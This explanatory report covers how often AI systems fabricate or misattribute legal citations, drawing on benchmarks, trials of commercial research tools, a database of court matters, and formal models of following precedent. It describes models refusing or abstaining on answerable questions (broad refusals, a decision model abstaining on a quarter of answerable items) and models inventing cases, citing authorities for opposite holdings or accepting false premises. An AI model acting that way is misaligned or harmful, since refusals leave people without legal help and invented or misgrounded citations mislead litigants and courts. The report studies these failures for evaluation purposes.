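About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o by mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

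It is unclear why the rate rose. Newer models' use of more obscure cases, which are harder to get right, may have contributed, but it does not alone explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. Newer models did cite less famous cases than GPT-3.5, whose typical case had been cited by other courts more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version. But the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases of all and also had the lowest fabrication rate.

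Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated only if no such case existed or the name did not match the numbers. They did not count a real case cited for a point it does not support, so the share of citations with any serious error is probably higher. However, their prompts came from filings in which AI had already made errors. If those topics are unusually hard, the rate for ordinary drafting may be lower. The experiment also covered only one company's models, and other systems may have higher or lower rates.

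Any measured fabrication rate also depends on the database that researchers check citations against, sometimes more than on the model. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) had four commercial models answer 100 questions about Ukrainian law, then looked up the statute articles they cited in an index built from Ukrainian court decisions. When the index covered about 33,000 decisions, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be fabricated. Ten weeks later it covered 58 million decisions, and the rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%. All 54 citations that the early index had flagged named real articles. The ranking of the four models also changed, so a court that used the early index to choose between them would have relied on differences that were largely noise.

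American databases have gaps as well. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations in federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Anyone who checked only CourtListener could conclude that human lawyers fabricated more citations than GPT-5.1 does. It therefore matters that the researchers also used Westlaw, which has better coverage but requires a subscription.

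### From one citation to a whole filing

Even a rate of 1.23% matters, because a filing usually cites many cases and a single fake one can get a lawyer into trouble. If each citation independently has probability *p* of being fabricated, a document with *n* citations has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing at least one fabrication.

| Rate per citation | At least one fake in 15 citations | Expected number of fakes in 15 |
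|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5 models) | 99% | 3.8 |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 64% | 1.0 |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 17% | 0.2 |

Even the best of the eight models, with a fabrication rate of 1.23%, would put at least one fake case into about one in six documents with 15 citations. Federal appeals briefs are often much longer, and at the same rate a brief with 100 citations would have a 71% chance of containing at least one. To keep the chance below 5% for a document with 15 citations, the rate would have to be below about 0.34%, or one citation in 290.

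The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong, because fabrications probably cluster. A model is likely to make up several cases on a topic it has learned little about, but may make up none in a brief about a famous doctrine. At the same average rate, clustering puts more fakes in fewer documents, so the percentages above probably overstate the share of affected documents somewhat. The expected number of fakes per document is the same with or without clustering.

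The number of fake cases in a document grows with both the fabrication rate and the number of citations. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than their predecessors, so a lower fabrication rate does not necessarily mean fewer fake cases.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The most recent evidence suggests that the best models now almost never make up statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. In one part, the models answered from memory, and the paper checked whether each section they cited appeared in a collection of 5,912 Thai laws. It excluded citations that the collection could neither confirm nor rule out.

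| Model | Fabricated sections, answering from memory |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

Finding no fake citations among 6,157 makes a true rate above about 0.05% unlikely, though it does not prove that the rate is zero. At 0.05%, a document with 15 citations would have less than a 1% chance of containing a fake. This is a very large improvement on the ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested, even though the citations are from a legal system that is presumably a small part of the training data.

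These models may not be as reliable on American cases. A country has far fewer statute sections than court decisions, and courts, lawyers and textbooks constantly repeat the important sections. A wrong guess at a statute section is also more likely to match a real one, as Alrajeh's results show. Of the fabrications in *NitiBench+*, 82% named a law that does not exist, which would have made them easy to spot. Most of these came from two weak models.

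A model that almost never fabricates sections of law can still cite the wrong ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using a score that is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. When the models answered from memory, even the best scored only about 0.6, although some of the sections the court had not relied on may still have been relevant.

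Differences between models matter when choosing a tool. Despite extra training for legal work, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal fabricated about 11% of sections, only slightly better than the 14.9% for the general model it was built from. Many of the people who rely on AI most heavily in court can't afford a good lawyer and may not pay for the best model. Liu and colleagues tested the models people got for free.

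### What retrieval changes

In a retrieval-based tool, the model can copy a name and page number from the text of a real case, which is much easier than recalling them. This should prevent most fabrications, provided the tool searches, finds something relevant, and doesn't add other cases from memory.

The first condition is not always met. In another part of *NitiBench+*, the models could search Thai law before answering. The 13 proprietary models then had fabrication rates at or near zero. But several small models never used the search tool, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, made up 19.2% of the sections it cited. Someone who bought a product built on such a model would see a system with access to a complete legal database, but its citations would still come from the model's memory.

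The best evidence on how retrieval affects finished legal work comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026). Law students completed six realistic assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They used Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, for some assignments and no AI for others. For the rest, they used o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering but had no legal database.

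LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which covered an earlier version of the study, reports that 127 students took part. Work done with Vincent AI contained 3 hallucinations in total, and work done with o1-preview contained 11. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI did not increase hallucinations compared with working without AI.

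These numbers are so small that if students used the two tools equally often and both were equally likely to cause an error, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would still come up about 6% of the time. The trial also counted mistakes in the work students handed in, after they had a chance to remove them, so it measures the tool and the user together. Courts arguably care about that combined result, though law students who know they are in a study may check more carefully than a busy lawyer. The direction of the result is consistent with how retrieval works, and I expect a larger trial to confirm it.

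Vincent AI improved the overall quality of the work by 8% to 15% on four of the six assignments, while o1-preview improved it by 10% to 28%. Only o1-preview made the legal analysis deeper. A court in 2024 might therefore have had to choose between better reasoning and fewer fake cases, but developers now combine strong reasoning models with retrieval, which largely removes the need to choose.

Retrieval can also fail if the database itself contains a fake case. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the fake *Varghese* decision to the sanctions ruling as an example, Westlaw and Lexis both initially added its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. According to UNC Law Library, they removed the text within days and later put warnings on decisions that discuss fabricated authorities. A retrieval-based tool searching during those days could have found *Varghese* in a trusted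 database. This problem is rare compared with citing a real case for a point it does not support. Retrieval does much less to prevent that error than to prevent invented cases, which helps explain why Magesh and colleagues still found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial tools.

### The cases that courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with hallucinated material. By October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, as Demir reports, and 1,264 of them were from 2026.

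The database includes a matter if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, but not if the other side only alleged it. It covers false quotations, misrepresented authorities and outdated law as well as fabricated cases. In November 2025, for example, a Canadian tribunal refused to consider fraud claims based on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained false quotations. Because of this broad coverage, and because one matter can involve several fake citations, the total is not a count of fake cases.

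Most of the people responsible for these citations in the United States had no lawyer. The database had 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, and UNC Law Library puts the split at about 60% self-represented litigants and 40% lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) suggests that self-represented litigants may also get more fabrications from the same model, because they describe their problem in vague or legally mistaken terms. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it directly.

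The lawyers in the database mostly work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was used in 18 of these and Westlaw's AI tools in six, so using a legal publisher's product does not guarantee accurate citations. But these figures do not show that small firms are more careless or that ChatGPT is less reliable than Westlaw, because they do not account for how many filings small firms make or how many lawyers draft with each tool.

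For the same reason, no one can calculate a fabrication rate from the database. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of filings drafted with AI or the number of citations in them, and nobody has counted either. The growth in 2026 could be due to less reliable tools, more people using them, or judges and opposing lawyers getting better at noticing fake citations. If use of AI tripled while the rate of fabrication halved, the number of fake citations would still rise by half.

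The numerator is incomplete too, because a case is counted only if someone notices the fake citation and a court mentions it in a decision that Charlotin can find. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a lawyer in Connecticut cited three fabricated cases against an opponent who had no lawyer. The judge noted that nobody on the other side was able to point them out, and the court had to investigate them itself. If it hadn't, the case would not be in the database.

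The American figures suggest that many cases are missing. About 720 of the 1,058 were in federal courts and only about 340 in state courts. Yet state courts handle the vast majority of civil cases, and according to Lou and Shin, about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million filed there each year involve at least one self-represented party. The gap probably exists because federal decisions are easier to find and state judges often deal with fake citations without a written opinion, rather than because fake citations are twice as common in federal court.

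The list also includes some mistakes apparently made without AI. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a federal court in Missouri found that an insurer's lawyers had cited cases that did not exist, and it did not believe their explanation of typing errors and poor eyesight. The matter is still listed, although the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person had made the mistakes without AI. Such entries are probably rare compared with the fakes that nobody noticed, so the total is best read as a rough minimum for the number of court matters affected by AI fabrications and related errors.

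## Real authorities cited for what they do not say

An unsupported citation refers to a real authority that does not support the claim made for it. In 2024, for example, Westlaw's AI research tool cited *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision about loan fraud. Its answer stated that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan gets back part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite.

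A database search will find *Robers*, but it will not check whether the holding supports the claim, so someone has to read the decision to catch the error. Courts still notice many such errors. According to Demir, 933 (42%) of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support.

### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of legal AI should measure legal warrant, a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage the case has reached. An authority warrants a claim if it meets five conditions:

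1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in that context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the legal status that the answer gives it, such as binding or only persuasive.

Checking that an authority exists covers only the first of the five conditions. None of them requires that the system used the authority to reach its answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz also limit the test to claims that could plausibly change what the user does, such as a deadline or a statement about who qualifies for a benefit.

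In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal the judgment, which the court entered on 1 May 2026. The system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a party is the United States or a federal agency, as the department is.

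The cited rule is real and binding, but it sets only the ordinary 30-day limit for appeals, which doesn't apply to a case against a federal agency. The correct deadline is 30 June. Under the 30-day limit it would be 1 June, because the 30th day, 31 May, is a Sunday. Someone who read the answer on 10 June would think it was too late to appeal when they still had almost three weeks.

If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have been correct. Whether a citation supports an answer therefore depends on the context. A warranted answer would give both time limits, explain that the 60-day limit applies to federal agencies, and tell the user to check who the parties are.

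Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which an answer can fail, and one answer can fail in several of them. The examples below come from their paper and from tests of commercial tools by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | An answer relies on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that is not in the rules. |
| Attribution | An answer cites *Robers* for the opposite of its holding. |
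| Authority status | An answer presents a dissenting judge's opinion as controlling law. |
| Jurisdiction | An answer to a tenant in British Columbia treats a California trial court's order as binding. |
| Time | An answer applies the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which the Supreme Court discarded in 2022. |
| Procedural stage | An answer turns a trial court's standard for awarding lawyers' fees into a standard for appeals. |
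| False premise | A user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, and the system supplies reasons. She had joined the majority. |
| Overreach | A tenant asks how long they have to file a claim over broken heating. The answer is 30 days, although the system doesn't know where they live. |

Better citations alone would not stop a system from accepting a false premise or overreaching, because these are faults in how it responds. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore score separately whether the system should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for more facts, warned or corrected the user, or declined.

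The paper tries out the framework on six questions with three answers each, all written for the test: a confident answer citing a real source on the topic, a broad refusal, and a carefully limited answer. All 18 answers pass a check that any cited sources exist. The paper labels only seven as adequate responses: the six limited answers and one confident answer about a case against a private company.

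The pilot shows that people can apply the labels and that the labels catch problems an existence check misses. It doesn't measure how often real systems make these mistakes, because no AI system wrote the answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz also designed the questions to bring out the failures and labelled their own answers, so the pilot doesn't show that independent lawyers would agree on the labels.

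Lawyers will disagree on some claims because the law is unsettled. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label those claims "unsettled" and penalise a system that presents one side as settled law. A system could still argue for changing the law if it stated the current law accurately, made clear that it was presenting an argument, and disclosed the authority against it. Expert time may be a bigger obstacle, since Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a 250-question test would take experts 125 to 250 hours to build.

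### Errors in commercial research tools

The best-known evidence on real products comes from Magesh and colleagues, who put 202 questions to three retrieval-based tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones they already knew the tools would get wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

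The researchers graded the answers by hand, first marking each one as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checking the citations in the correct ones. A correct answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support its main claims or did not apply. For example, the statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A correct answer with no citation for its main claims was "ungrounded".

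Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. Another grader independently labeled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
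| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The often-quoted range of 17% to 33% is the share of answers with at least one error, and those errors include false statements, with or without a citation, as well as unsupported citations. It is therefore not a rate of unsupported citations alone. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it so often gave no complete answer.

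The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. In one case, it described a policy announced by the company behind the game *Second Life* as the court's own ruling.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations that Westlaw flags as bad law but kept the text that depended on them. If so, users had no citation to check for the claims most likely to be wrong.

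LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". At best, this was true only in that the links led to real documents. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis still promoted the researchers' study as a win over its rival, in a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

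The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected, and a spokesperson said in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the product was not meant for researching primary law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had challenged an executive's claim about another product, AI-Assisted Research, without testing it. Both criticisms were fair, although Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

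Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, showed about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask. This objection has some merit, because Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and do not claim that their rates hold for lawyers' typical questions. But hallucinations were also common on general research and bar exam questions, and the company's reply does not include the questions or grades from its tests.

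Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares the company's 90% accuracy figure with the study's 42%. The comparison probably overstates the disagreement, because a quarter of Westlaw's answers in the study were incomplete rather than wrong.

The products have changed since the 2024 test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel in August 2025. No independent team appears to have repeated the test on them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of this research, finds that new evaluations appear slowly while the field changes fast, and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time.

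*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test, though it examined a different feature offered by the same two companies, one that surveys the law of all 50 states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found.

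Both scores may be somewhat too low. The answer key came from a survey by government lawyers, who had overlooked some provisions. Afane and colleagues corrected for these gaps only when scoring STARA, a tool that some of them had helped build, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to leave out of its prompts most of the background they gave the other systems.

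Lawyers get research questions wrong too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 American legal research questions to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The four AI products averaged 80% accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025). LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scored within four points of the legal products. But neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, so these results don't show whether the tools that judges use most have improved.

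### Using a model to check citations

Reading every cited decision takes time, so a court might want a second model to compare each claim with its source. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested this in *When Citations Mislead?*, presented at the AI and law conference ICAIL. They used an LLM to write short descriptions of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court, in the style of the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation. They then had an LLM alter these descriptions so that the decision contradicted them or contained nothing to support them.

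A quarter of the 3,396 resulting claims were accurate. Seven models received each claim with the full decision and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found.

| Alteration | Correct label | Average accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
| Reversing the outcome | Refuted | 96% |
| Swapping in another name or statute from the decision | Refuted | 91% |
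| Attributing the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| Adding a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | Not found | 81% |
| Claiming that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses | Not found | 80% |
| Adding a relevant precedent that the decision does not cite | Not found | 72% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 97% overall. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 95%, GLM-4.7 94%, Qwen3-235B 93%, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B 81%. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not mention. Llama accepted 49% of these unmentioned claims. A contradiction is probably easier to spot because one conflicting passage is enough, whereas a model has to check the whole decision to be sure that it doesn't mention a claim.

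Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the section number of the traffic law. The description is legally accurate, and a lawyer might well accept the claim, but Demir and Canbaz count accepting it as an error because the words are not in the decision.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and tested whether models could judge if the text on the cited page supported the claim. Models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but only 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when Verma changed just the page number within the same case. They often accepted the wrong page because it was on the same topic.

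Models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms. In opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%.

False alarms matter because most citations in a typical brief are presumably correct. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of wrong pages in opinions and flagged 13% of valid citations. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and two of them give the wrong page. At those rates, the model would catch about one of the two errors and flag about five valid citations. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would read about six instead of 40, but would miss about one error. The strongest models of late 2026 were not in either test and may do better.

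### When no authority fits

When no authority supports an answer, or the search doesn't find one, the system should abstain, which means declining to answer or narrowing the answer to what it can support. For the tenant with broken heating, it could explain how to request repairs and ask where they live before giving a deadline.

Demir's October 2026 experiment measured how often models abstain when asked to choose the holding that a cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Demir tested six ordinary LLMs and four "decision models", which are built on LLMs but return a probability for each option instead of text.

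| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it abstained on about a quarter of the items that had a right answer. Asking a model for its confidence may not help much. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding on items where none of the options was right.

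Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of items and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. Per 100 items, the pair therefore avoids 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it is better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. In court it is surely much worse than that, because a wrong citation can end up in a ruling and an unnecessary review takes a few minutes.

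These results come from one artificial kind of missing authority. In practice, Demir notes, the only case on the point may have been overruled or come from the wrong jurisdiction, and models may handle those situations better or worse.

A system that refused every question would never cite a wrong authority, but it would be useless. Taranukhin and Shwartz count all six broad refusals in their pilot as failures because each withheld information the system could safely have given. They cite a finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get no legal help or not enough for 92% of their civil legal problems. For someone with no lawyer and an appeal deadline in three weeks, a refusal may do as much harm as a wrong answer.

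How cautious a tool should be therefore depends on who uses it and for what. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should decide this, not the vendor. The same reasoning applies to courts, but they can make that choice only if vendors publish how often each tool cites an authority when none fits and how often it refuses when a good one was available.

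## What following precedent requires, and how far models do it

A draft ruling can cite only real cases, describe each one correctly, and still reach a result that those cases rule out. Fidelity to precedent means deciding a new case consistently with the past decisions that bind the court. It is a property of the decision, so a ruling that mentions no cases can have it and a ruling full of accurate citations can lack it. (Whether a model that cites a precedent actually relied on it is a separate matter, which researchers test by swapping the authority and seeing if the answer changes.)

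Fidelity to precedent also differs from predicting what a court will do. A program might predict many appeals correctly from the judges' names and the type of claim, without using any law. A program that predicted every decision correctly would also reproduce the judges' mistakes.

A decision can also follow precedent faithfully without being fair. In some legal systems, a past decision is only evidence of what the law is, and a judge who finds it unpersuasive can set it aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that in common-law systems, the decision partly makes the law. Later courts must follow it even if they think it was wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it, so three judges who disagreed with the Eleventh Circuit's reading of "physically restrained" still applied it to Joseph Deleon.

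A court bound by a precedent must either follow it or distinguish it, which leaves the court some freedom. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away trust property, and a court rules that the recipient must return it because they paid nothing for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but then used the property as security for a loan. The later court may decide that this makes a difference and let the recipient keep the property. Even a trial court can distinguish a higher court's decision, though it can't overrule one.

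No two cases are identical, so a court that could distinguish a precedent on any difference would never have to follow one. An account of fidelity to precedent has to explain which differences count.

### Factors in HYPO and CATO

HYPO, the 1980s program for trade-secret disputes, compared cases by their factors, coded facts that favour one side or the other. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) shows how this worked for three real cases. In two of them, *Yokana* and *American Precision*, a former employee had taken product information to the defendant, and others could have learned the secret by reverse-engineering the product. In *Yokana* the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, while in *American Precision* the defendant knew it was confidential.

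The handbook treats a third case, *Mason*, as the new dispute. *Mason* shares two factors with *American Precision* and one with *Yokana*, so *American Precision* is the closer match. But *Mason* also has three factors that *American Precision* lacks, including security measures and a disclosure during negotiations. HYPO could turn such differences into arguments for each side, but it had no rule for when a difference allows a court not to follow a precedent.

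CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1990s, added a way to judge how much a difference between cases matters. It arranges 26 trade-secret factors under broader concerns and legal issues. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that had no security measures and lost its claim against a former employee. In the new case, the company also had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement, but the employee knew the information was confidential.

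CATO links that knowledge to a broader concern, whether the employee had notice of confidentiality. The company's lawyer can emphasise the difference because nothing in the old case supported the company on that point. If the old case had contained some other sign of notice, the employee's lawyer could downplay the difference by arguing that the earlier court had considered the same concern and still ruled for the employee.

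### Horty's reason model

The philosopher John Horty used factors to define when a precedent binds a court, and Mullins (2026) sets out the definitions in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. A past case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which is the set of factors the court relied on in favour of the winning side. The court's ruling gave this reason more weight than the factors favouring the losing side, singly or together.

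Formally, a case ranks one set of factors, U, below another, V, if U contains only factors that were present in the case and favoured the loser, and V contains the court's whole reason and nothing that favours the loser. A group of precedents is inconsistent if, for some U and V, it ranks U below V and also V below U. If the existing precedents are consistent, a court may make any decision that keeps them consistent. It must rule for one side if every reason available for the other side would make them inconsistent.

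Take a plaintiff who adopted security measures (p1) but disclosed the secret in negotiations with the defendant (d1). The court ruled for the plaintiff because of the security measures. This precedent ranks the disclosure below the security measures, written {d1} < {p1}.

In a second dispute with the same two factors, d1 is the only reason to rule for the defendant. Ruling for that reason would imply {p1} < {d1}, which reverses the precedent's ranking, so the plaintiff must win.

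In a third dispute, the defendant has also worked out the secret by reverse engineering the product (d2). The court now has four possible decisions:

| Winner and reason | Main ranking the decision adds | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, because of p1 | {d1, d2} < {p1} | Yes, this follows the precedent |
| Defendant, because of d1 | {p1} < {d1} | No, the precedent ranks them the other way |
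| Defendant, because of d2 | {p1} < {d2} | Yes, this distinguishes the precedent |
| Defendant, because of d1 and d2 together | {p1} < {d1, d2} | Yes, this distinguishes it more narrowly |

The first court never weighed security measures against reverse engineering, so a later court can treat reverse engineering as decisive without contradicting that decision. But the later court can't reach a different result based on the disclosure alone, because the first court already weighed the disclosure.

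The court's choice of reason also affects later cases. If it relies on reverse engineering alone, the combined ranking is {d1} < {p1} < {d2}. The defendant must then win a fourth dispute that involves security measures and reverse engineering but no disclosure. If the court relies on both disclosure and reverse engineering, it has ranked only the two together above security measures, so the fourth dispute could go either way.

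Horty also defined a weaker test, the result model, which leaves out the court's reason. Under this test, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the winner and no additional factor favouring the loser. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which every court relies on all the factors in the winner's favour.

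Both models require the plaintiff to win the second dispute, and both leave the third open. They can disagree about the fourth, where the defendant received no disclosure and so has a weaker case than the defendant who won the third. Under the result model, the court is therefore free to rule for the plaintiff, even if the earlier court relied on reverse engineering alone.

### Where the ranking is hard to establish

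Both models take the factors and the court's reason as given. In practice, courts rarely state their holdings in a definitive form, and when they do, the exact wording doesn't bind later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court that held a manufacturer liable after a woman fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. That holding might cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

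The same difficulty affects the trade-secret example. The precedent helps a company that only locked its filing cabinet if p1 means "took any security measures", but probably doesn't if p1 means "took strict security measures". *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that counting similarities can't settle such questions, because deciding which similarities matter requires a principle that connects the two cases, and choosing that principle is partly a value judgement.

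Later courts sometimes change the holding even when it was clear. In an example from Mullins, a court rules that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to let a dog on board. The court's reason is that the dog was an assistance animal, and the dog was also on a leash. A later case involves an assistance dog that is not on a leash. Under the reason model, the passenger should win, but the later court could reread the first ruling as requiring both an assistance animal and a leash, and rule for the airline.

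Mullins proves that if courts could freely reread precedents as resting on narrower reasons, the reason model would turn into the result model, because each precedent's reason could be narrowed until it included every factor that had favoured the winner. Mullins therefore classes such rereading as a limited form of overruling. It removes part of the precedent's original ranking, whereas distinguishing a case keeps that ranking and adds a new one. The legal scholar Richard Re similarly argues that narrowing an unambiguous precedent partially overrules it and needs special justification. An AI tool that drafts reasons should therefore make clear when its argument depends on rereading a holding, because a lower court may have no power to accept that argument.

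Full overruling removes every ranking that came from the old case. If a higher court overruled the first trade-secret decision, the ranking {d1} < {p1} would disappear, and a later court could rule for a defendant because of the disclosure alone. The basic reason model doesn't include dates or court ranks, so someone has to remove overruled and non-binding decisions before applying it.

Sometimes the decisions that remain contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff won one case but lost a second, although the second had more factors in the plaintiff's favour and fewer against. Horty's test assumes that the precedents are already consistent, so it doesn't settle a new dispute that both cases cover.

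*A Modal Logic* extends the model to resolve such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts. The correct rule depends on the court. A later Supreme Court decision normally prevails over an earlier one, but an Eleventh Circuit panel has to follow the earlier of two conflicting panel decisions, because the second panel had no power to depart from the first. A tool that always applied the newest case would resolve the panel conflict incorrectly.

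Neither model tests whether the original ranking was sensible. English courts long applied the doctrine of common employment, under which an employer was not liable if one worker injured another. Few people would defend it now, but a system that followed precedent perfectly would have applied it too. According to Mullins, the House of Lords avoided the doctrine before its abolition by rereading the old precedents as covering only workers engaged in the same enterprise or activity.

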